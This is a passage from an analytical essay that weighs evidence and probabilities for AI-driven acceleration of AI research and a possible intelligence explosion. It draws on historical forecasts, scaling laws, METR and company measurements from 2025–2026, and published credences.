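Oriti makes the same complaint about Dawid's use of history. The argument requires evidence that physicists trusted each theory mainly because it met the criteria, and that theories meeting them rarely failed. A few examples of success show neither, and choosing them after the outcomes are known risks cherry-picking. Some philosophers think nobody could draw a fair sample of past theories. Nyström answers that the difficulty of counting them doesn't make it impossible, and that a rough range would often be enough. He grants that with few cases, the result depends heavily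 on a person's initial beliefs.

Even a reliable success rate might not apply to the next theory. The philosopher Florian Boge imagines a group of ancient Greek weather forecasters who have been somewhat successful, and asks why anyone should expect the same of a newcomer just because she also talks about the weather. Nyström thinks anyone who sets aside the group's record has to identify a relevant difference between her and the others. That rule is fair when little else is known, but for AI the relevant differences are easy to name, and they depend on which group the argument is supposed to belong to.

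### Which record does the AI argument inherit?

Dawid's rule for choosing precedents doesn't help here, because it selects theories that had no known rivals, and the acceleration claim has several. Oriti points out that even in physics, a new theory can often be traced to more than one tradition. The self-improvement argument could plausibly be judged by the record of people who predicted superintelligence, of researchers who extrapolated trends in AI, or of economists and others who used growth models beyond the conditions they were built for.

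The record of dated predictions is poor. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by the end of the century. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Those dates, 1985, 2000 and 2023, passed without such machines. Vinge also gave a looser range, from 2005 to 2030, which is still open. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil set dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for what he calls the singularity, and these are also still open.

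El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, counts the sixty years since Good's paper as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But Good's argument is about what happens once machines can do AI research, and for nearly all of that time no machine could. The sixty years therefore contain almost no trials of his argument, and with no trials the formula above gives 0.5, its starting value.

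El Louadi also presents two charts. The first shows smooth progress up to the third quarter of 2025, with no sign of acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth of training compute, using a formula that links compute to performance, so a sudden improvement in software would not have appeared on it. The second shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The best models already scored close to 90 percent in 2024, and scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink.

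### Extrapolated trends in AI

Researchers who extrapolated measured trends have done better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). These relationships are called scaling laws. El Louadi, a sceptic, accepts that they have held over more than six orders of magnitude. OpenAI used the same regularity to successfully forecast some of GPT-4's properties from much smaller models, in work published in 2023.

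Some predictions failed. The 2020 paper recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that this was wrong by training a model a quarter the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text, which took the same compute and gave better results. Forecasts of particular skills were even less accurate. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13 percent by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50 percent.

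This record is respectable, but it supports a different claim. A scaling law relates performance to the resources people put in. If the hardware and the training method stay fixed, it predicts no progress, so its success can't show whether better software would make software improve faster. Profumo finds the same mismatch in the defence of naturalness, where the successes are real but support a better-grounded idea than the one being defended.

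### Growth models outside their original range

The third record is the closest in form to the self-improvement argument. Its best-known forecast is from *Doomsday*, in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) predicted that world population would become infinite in November 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years. They assumed that people who can communicate become more productive as their numbers rise, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population over about 100 generations, with a typical error of 7 percent.

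Von Foerster and his colleagues were confident partly because their predicted date for infinite population seemed stable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also noted that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That is true of the time covered, but they predicted that the population would grow without limit in that short period.

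The table compares their formula with what happened. The actual figures are rounded.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

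Later writers disagree about when the forecast failed. A 2010 abstract from the Canadian Mathematical Society notes that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, the population was still ahead of schedule. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes a growing divergence since the late 1970s. They can both be right because, as the two columns of growth rates show, growth stopped accelerating decades before the total fell behind the curve. Someone looking for acceleration in AI should therefore watch how long each doubling takes, since the level of capability could stay on an accelerating curve for years after the acceleration had ended.

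Refitting the curve did not settle the year in which population would become infinite. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), by the physicist Victor Yakovenko, recounts that two researchers with data up to 2000 tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three years were usable with slightly different exponents, from 0.88 to 1.14. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko finds that the population followed this kind of curve only from about 1700 and departed from it in the 21st century. He now predicts a peak around 2030.

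The forecast failed because falling birth rates broke the positive feedback between population and productivity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (November 2026) derives the forecast's curve by assuming that this feedback is weak, an approximation that stops being valid as the population approaches infinity. The paper is right about that, but the approximation cannot explain the failed forecast, because the same feedback makes growth even faster in the paper's full equation.

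Alexander (2019), in *1960*, accepts this explanation and suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers. If so, the failed forecast is a reason to worry that some link in the loop may break, but it doesn't show that the equation is wrong when the loop is intact.

It would also be unfair to treat the forecast as a sincere prophecy. The paper's subtitle makes the date conditional on growth continuing as before, and Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. The paper was also right to predict, against pessimists who expected famine, that technology would keep feeding a growing population for at least three more generations. Food production per person has risen since 1960.

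Growth models that assume no acceleration have a better record. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that extending the 1880–1929 trend in American income per person would have predicted the 1987 level to within about 5 percent, despite the Depression and the Second World War in between.

### How the choice of class changes the answer

Applying the same formula to each record shows how far the answer depends on the choice.

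| Class | Hits | Misses | Chance for the next member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions about machines | None yet | Simon (1985), Good (2000), Vinge (2023) | 0.20 |
| Extrapolated AI trends | Scaling of error (from 2020), GPT-4 (2023) | Model size (2022), mathematics scores (2022) | 0.50 |
| Growth models with acceleration | None | World population (2026) | 0.33 |
| All growth models | American income (1987) | World population (2026) | 0.50 |

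These figures are not credences in the acceleration claim. The samples are tiny, and a different author could change any row by adding a case. The last row rises to 0.50 only because it includes a forecast that succeeded by assuming steady growth, which does little to support acceleration. The misses were also in different directions, since the predictions about machines set dates that were too early, while the mathematics forecast failed because AI improved much faster than the forecasters expected.

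Models of accelerating growth seem the most relevant class, because they share the feedback loop that the argument depends on. But only one example here belongs to that class, and human parents, unlike AI companies, were not trying to keep the loop going. A better class would be research fields in which machines took over the research while the stock of hardware stayed fixed, and somebody measured whether progress accelerated, but there are no such fields so far.

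## What would test the claim, and what has been found so far

AI research could become the first field in which machines take over the work and somebody measures whether progress accelerates. Machines haven't taken over the work yet, but since 2025 researchers have measured how much AI helps developers, how well it improves software without human help, and how fast AI capabilities are rising.

### What each claim predicts

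If the speed-up claim is right, the same people with the same computing power should get more research done when they use AI. On the rival view, AI makes no difference or slows them down. Researchers can test this directly by randomly assigning who may use AI.

The acceleration claim predicts that once AI does the research on fixed hardware, the doublings of software efficiency will keep getting shorter. If r is below 1, they will get longer, and if compute is the limit, they will eventually stop getting shorter. These outcomes look similar at first. In the earlier examples with r at 1.2 and 0.8, a lab could easily miss the small change between the first doubling and the second, but the fifth takes twice as long on the slower path as on the faster one.

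The explosion claim is that each doubling also takes less time than the last, until many years of progress happen in one year. Until an explosion happens, evidence for or against the claim has to come from studying what could stop the process early, such as a minimum training time or research tasks that AI can't do.

### Why faster progress is not enough

A lab can improve its models faster because it has bought more chips, hired more people or found a better training method. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to bring six months of progress in two on the company's own capability index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations. First, the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals. Second, Anthropic might have increased its training compute by more than it could keep doing. (Mythos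 cost about five times as much, which suggests that it was about five times as large.) Third, AI might have started to learn general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help with long tasks, however long they are. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive.

Only the last explanation involves AI speeding up AI research, and Todd thought the first two more plausible.

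An index built from benchmark scores has no natural unit, so a bend in its curve may partly reflect how its designers spaced the scores. Two indexes that bend at the same time may both have this problem, since such indexes often draw on similar tests.

Even a lasting rise in pace that AI had clearly caused would establish only the speed-up claim.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose three experiments. They think we have already learned most of what we can from statistics on past research, and that experiments would now teach us more.

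One test is to measure how much software progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. For example, an experimenter could train models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data. If better data explains most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill might lower their credence in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

Another experiment would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they discover. This would show how well extra thinking replaces extra experiments, which the elasticity σ describes. The answer matters because the role of compute strongly affects estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's spending and staff numbers is close to 1, but it falls to about a third if compute has a weight of two thirds in research.

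The remaining experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, a shortage of compute would matter less.

Testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do the last experiment properly. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything, because the growth model itself may be wrong. None of the three experiments would show whether AI can do every research task. Tracking the barriers to automation, such as how much data AI needs to learn something new and whether it can learn on the job, would be more useful for that.

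Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes a cheaper check that companies could run with their own models. Some algorithms help more at larger scales, so a lab that adds compute after discovering one may mistake part of the extra compute's effect for software progress. Davidson suggests training a model with this year's algorithms on last year's amount of compute, then working out how much compute last year's algorithms would have needed to match it.

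In Davidson's invented example, the usual method gives an efficiency gain of 3.3 times and the corrected method gives 2.5. He expects the real correction to be small. But r depends on the number of doublings, and these gains amount to 1.7 and 1.3 doublings, so an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91. Because the numbers are invented, they aren't evidence that r is below 1, but a correction of this size would be enough to change whether it is. That is a good reason for companies to publish the real figures, as Davidson asks.

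### Does AI make researchers faster?

In 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

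By contrast, METR's follow-up, *Progress Report* (2026), concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that the trial design has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to work without it. The trial therefore missed some of the work where AI probably helped most. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much they got done.

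Researchers report much larger gains in surveys. According to Todd, the median answer from Anthropic's researchers in February 2026 was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and the average answer for Mythos Preview was four times. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, staff were informally reporting about twelve times. The 2025 trial makes it hard to take such numbers at face value. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

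Counting output can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. On METR's *Notes* page, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated the gain at about 1.6 times in the spring, when Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain.

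This is fairly strong evidence that AI speeds up programming, but weaker evidence that it speeds up AI research as a whole. Researchers also need compute, and Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain in their productivity would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The self-reports rose from two to twelve within a year, but they measure how much work people think they get done, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the software is improving faster.

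### AI agents on a controlled task

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR used it to compare people with AI agents.

To find out how much work progress takes, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind other entries. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or $2,400, for each 1 percent cut in training time. At that rate, halving training time would take roughly 1,100 hours.

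METR's researchers were surprised to find that the cost of an improvement had stayed about the same. Taken literally, this would mean that ideas in the contest are not getting harder to find and that β is near zero, which would favour acceleration. But METR calls the language model's estimates very speculative. Contributors can also borrow ideas from the rest of the field, and the public record leaves out failed attempts.

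METR then let AI agents work on the problem alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. It measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which people achieve more than the agent for the same money. After METR had spent more than $10,000, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. A person with $3,000 would cut the training time by a little over 1 percent, so people outperformed even the best agent on improvements larger than that. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested them.

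In most runs, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, so this high share may not mean that compute is the bottleneck.

These results are some evidence that the agents METR tested could not yet do this kind of research alone. They don't show how much an agent helps a person, and companies have since released stronger models. The contest model is tiny by current standards, so a method that works on it may fail on frontier models. The measure will be more informative once METR has repeated it with several generations of AI. If the horizon grows until AI is the better buy at every budget, the assumption that AI can replace researchers will at least hold for this task.

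### Trends up to April 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results from earlier ones. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date.

Progress had sped up on three measures: Epoch's index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that AI completes half the time. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

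The fourth measure came from a set of unusual programming tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

This is good evidence that capabilities began improving faster, but hardly any evidence for the self-improvement argument, because a new training method explains the change. Neither of the two lines bends upward, but several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data don't rule out acceleration. The three measures that sped up mostly concern mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, which makes models easier to train. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

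### Three companies in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, new evidence came from inside three leading AI companies. METR studied Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Google DeepMind reported on its own progress, which Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

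| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Index of benchmark scores | Rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss on the company's own code | Falling 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as before |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | Rising steadily, with no significant speed-up |

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the main estimate of the speedup. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is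 not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They do have access to the public models, and some interpret those models' progress differently. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled about a year later, and no company's has doubled twice. On this reading, Anthropic was late to benefit from the same training method. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that METR's graph also fits a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

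Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the redacted material, argues that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' work. That work is only one input to progress, so AI may have had to multiply it by about ten. Because the easier discoveries run out sooner at a faster pace, AI's contribution also has to keep growing to maintain that pace. If this is right, AI researchers could be improving very quickly while the pace stays doubled, but a steady doubled pace would also be compatible with an r below 1.

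METR's assessment is the best evidence so far for the speed-up claim. It is much weaker evidence for the acceleration claim, because most rival accounts also predict a single rise in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck in sight. That extrapolation assumes the gains compound, which is the point in dispute, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

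The break in OpenAI's losses is larger and more surprising, because standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives figures including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics.

However, the comparison period is one in which OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems early in 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 averages about 0.06 a year over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5. The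 recent rate of 0.156 a year is less than three times that.

Toby Ord suggests that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into units.

The loss also leaves out everything that models learn after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that models with freely available weights would still have improved about half as fast if their loss had stayed the same. A sudden fall in the loss also need not appear in other measures. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår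 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indexes show no sudden change to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

OpenAI's data are therefore strong evidence that its pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but weak evidence that AI was the reason. A backlog of human research would produce the same curve, so the data add little support for the acceleration claim.

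AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the company found no significant speed-up. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organisational investment. These findings count against inferring faster research from the amount of code AI writes, but they are only weak evidence against the acceleration claim, which concerns research that AI does without people.

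Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to contradict the report a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) quotes an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. The index is better evidence than his remark. AI's contribution may have grown since the company collected its data, or he may have been using the term loosely to mean any help from AI.

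The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, and it has shortened its forecasts largely for that reason. In the spring, according to Todd, its team put the gain in researchers' productivity near Greenblatt's 1.6. The new estimate supports the speed-up claim, but it may not be independent of METR's assessment, which came out five days earlier and also concerns a single lab.

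### Could any result count against the argument?

Some critics think no possible observation could refute the self-improvement argument. If progress stays steady, supporters can say that AI has not yet taken over enough of the research. If progress slows after AI takes over, they can blame a shortage of compute, which they can treat as one of Chalmers's defeaters. If a predicted date passes, they can choose a later one.

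Some predictions are open to this criticism. Jakub Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate, the company would reach that range about five or six months after the model with a loss of 0.76. But unless he says what counts as transformative, nobody will be able to tell whether his prediction was wrong.

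The criticism applies less to the claims themselves. Evidence about the speed-up claim has already shown that some people overestimated the effect and others underestimated it. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. By Mowshowitz's account, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic. The acceleration claim is harder to test because it applies only once AI does the research, which hasn't happened yet. But researchers can measure r and σ before then, much as Fermi's group measured k in small piles.

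Supporters can also say in advance what would change their minds. Todd did this in the spring by listing what to watch over the following three months, including whether the next one or two major models would score above the trend and whether the price of compute would keep rising. Sceptics need to do the same, because otherwise they can attribute any speed-up to a new training method after the fact. The explanations that nostalgebraist and gw offer can be tested this way, since each implies something about what should happen next.

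| What to measure | If the recent gains were one-time | If AI's gains are compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index | Continues at about the new pace | The pace rises again without a new training method |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls more slowly once the backlog runs out | Keeps falling as fast, or faster |
| Time per doubling of efficiency, with compute held fixed | Stays the same or grows | Shrinks several times in a row |

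A second rise at Anthropic would be hard to explain on nostalgebraist's account, and a long period at the present pace would count against rapid compounding. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes, so outsiders can now follow that measure at two companies. The bottom row would be the most informative, but it depends on figures that companies have a commercial reason to keep secret. Anthropic told METR that it had made its redactions to avoid speeding up other AI developers.

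## From the strength of the argument to a number

People who have to make decisions before the most informative measurements become public need a credence to work with. To get one from an estimate of r, they also have to judge how likely the growth model behind the estimate is to be wrong, and what to expect if it is.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem using the safety of particle colliders. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. That is the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. But physicists make mistakes, so the overall chance is:

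P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the calculated figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

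Doubt about an argument raises very low estimates and reduces very high ones. Ord and colleagues expect it to make little difference to moderate ones, perhaps turning 10 percent into 10.001 percent. That is right if serious flaws are rare. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best ones. But the case for self-improvement depends on several untested assumptions, and the odds that it contains a serious flaw could easily be about even.

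An argument can be flawed in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its calculations. For self-improvement, the theory is economists' account of how ideas produce growth. The model applies it to AI systems on fixed hardware, and the calculations yield a value of r.

Ord found a possible flaw in the model. In the usual equation, growth that accelerates also reaches infinity on a particular date. But if capability A increases at a rate proportional to A × log(A), it outgrows every exponential without ever reaching infinity. The usual equation excludes this case because modellers chose a convenient form. The flaw would invalidate a forecast of infinite capability but not the claim that growth accelerates, so the chance that an argument is sound depends on which claim it is meant to support.

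### A worked example

Consider the acceleration claim, assuming that AI already does all of the research. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the claim has a 0.6 chance of being true if the argument is sound and a 0.1 chance if it isn't, and that the two cases are equally likely. The credence is then:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35

The first number is well below 1 because r is uncertain even if the growth model is sound. In their model for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, which implies about a 60 percent chance that r exceeds 1. The 0.1 allows for acceleration from causes the argument doesn't cover.

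Suppose new evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. It doubles the odds of the claim from about 0.54 (0.35 to 0.65) to 1.08, which is a credence of about 0.52. It also raises the chance that the argument is sound from 0.50 to 0.59.

The table shows the final credence when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input (original value) | Lower value | Credence | Higher value | Credence |
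|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the claim if the argument is sound (0.6) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Chance of the claim if it is unsound (0.1) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Chance that the argument is sound (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| How many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true (2) | 1 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.68 |

The credence depends most on the strength of the evidence, then on the chance that the argument is sound, partly because some inputs can plausibly vary more than others. Before the new evidence is counted, adding 0.1 to any one of the first three inputs raises the credence by 0.05. The strength of the evidence, by contrast, has no upper limit. If the evidence were ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the credence would be 0.84.

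The measurements of 2026 are only weak evidence of acceleration, so a factor of 2 is probably too high. A factor of 1.5 would give a credence of 0.45. With all four inputs at their lower values the credence is 0.10, and with all four at their higher values it is 0.89. People can therefore disagree widely about acceleration just because they chose different inputs.

Sceptics also have to allow for the possibility that their arguments are wrong. Suppose a critic thinks acceleration has only a 0.01 chance if Thorstad's objections are sound and a 0.3 chance if they are not. If the critic is 80 percent sure the objections are sound, the resulting credence in acceleration is about 0.07, seven times the 0.01 figure.

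### Multiplying premises

Critics sometimes break an argument into steps and multiply the probabilities. The explosion claim requires AI that can do every research task, copies that can replace researchers, an r above 1 on fixed hardware, and short enough cycles. If each has a probability of 0.7, the product is 0.24.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities together is correct only if the premises are independent, and these probably aren't. AI that turned out to be good at open-ended research might also design cheaper experiments and find ways to shorten training. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that AI turns out to be good at such research, and that each premise independently has a 0.95 chance of being true if it does and a 0.45 chance if it doesn't. Each premise still has a 0.7 chance overall, but the chance that all four are true is 0.43, while multiplying 0.7 four times gives 0.24. To avoid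 this error, a critic has to estimate how likely each premise is given that the earlier ones are true.

Ord and colleagues argue that errors in a theory and errors in a model built on it shouldn't be treated as separate risks. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactive decay, which supplies extra heat, and this gap in his theory also made his model wrong.

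Even a correct product covers only one route to the outcome. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that AI could also improve hardware, and cites a model in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research can cause an explosion even if some tasks stay hard to automate. This route would probably be slower because chip factories take years to build. The acceleration claim holds hardware fixed, so success by this route would not make it true, but anyone worried about many years of progress in one year should count it. If the software route has a 0.35 chance, and hardware has a 0.1 chance of producing the same outcome when software doesn't, the total is about 0.42.

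Supporters can make the opposite mistake by treating routes that would fail together as independent. Five independent routes with a 0.2 chance each give a 0.67 chance that at least one succeeds. But if ideas became much harder to find, both hardware and software research would slow down.

Independent arguments reduce the risk of a shared flaw. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. The study argued that any tiny black holes would decay, and that even if they didn't, dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The second argument would hold even if the first were wrong. The estimates of r from chess, computer vision and other fields offer less protection, because they all rely on the same growth equation.

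### What the published credences are about

Published probabilities for an intelligence explosion differ by more than a factor of six, but many of them describe different events.

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated for Forethought how fast AI would progress after full automation. They assume that a company has replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, that compute stays constant, and that nobody pauses for safety or legal reasons. Under these assumptions, they put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year at about 60 percent, and of more than ten years of progress at about 20 percent. They give no date for full automation, and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers."

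Their 60 percent is not their probability of acceleration, although it matches their probability that r is above 1. Their median guess is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so at that pace software alone would bring four years of progress in the first year, even without further acceleration. Ten years of progress in one year usually requires further acceleration, so the 20 percent is more relevant to the explosion claim.

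These probabilities are also conditional on the model being adequate. To reach an overall credence, a reader still has to account for the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance that full automation never happens.

In the same month, METR (2025) published a pilot survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on many kinds of questions. They estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting progress from extra computing power. The median was 20 percent for the AI forecasters and 8 percent for the superforecasters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses these medians to illustrate expert disagreement, though with 18 participants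 they are only suggestive.

The AI Futures Project's ranges are for when certain systems will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A short gap between these two systems would suggest rapid progress, but neither forecast includes an estimate of how many years' worth of progress would happen in one year.

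The most direct comparison comes from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Erdil put the chance of an explosion from software alone in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, giving ten years of progress in six months as an example of such an explosion. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

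| Who | Event | Conditions and dates | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Over 3 years of progress in under a year, from software alone | After full automation, no date | About 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Over 10 years of progress in under a year, from software alone | After full automation, no date | About 20% |
| AI forecasters in the 2025 survey | Six years of progress in two, from any source | Before 2029 | 20% |
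| Superforecasters in the 2025 survey | Six years of progress in two, from any source | Before 2029 | 8% |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Erdil | Software-only explosion | Within three years of November 2026 | 10–20% |
| Kokotajlo | Software-only explosion | Within three years of November 2026 | Over 50% |

Different dates may explain most of the gap between 60 percent and the AI forecasters' 20 percent. Both figures concern progress at about three times the usual pace, but the survey's two-year period can end before 2029 only if the fast progress begins by about the start of 2027. Someone could accept the 60 percent, give AI a 30 percent chance of taking over the research by then, and arrive at 18 percent.

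Erdil is also less of an outlier than his role in the debate suggests. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of ten years of progress within four months at about 10 percent, which implies a chance between 10 and 20 percent for ten years within six months. That is roughly Erdil's figure, but his already includes the risk that AI won't take over the research in time. He gave his example offhand, so the comparison is loose, but he may be at least as confident in an explosion of that size as Davidson and Houlden, who are two of its best-known modellers.

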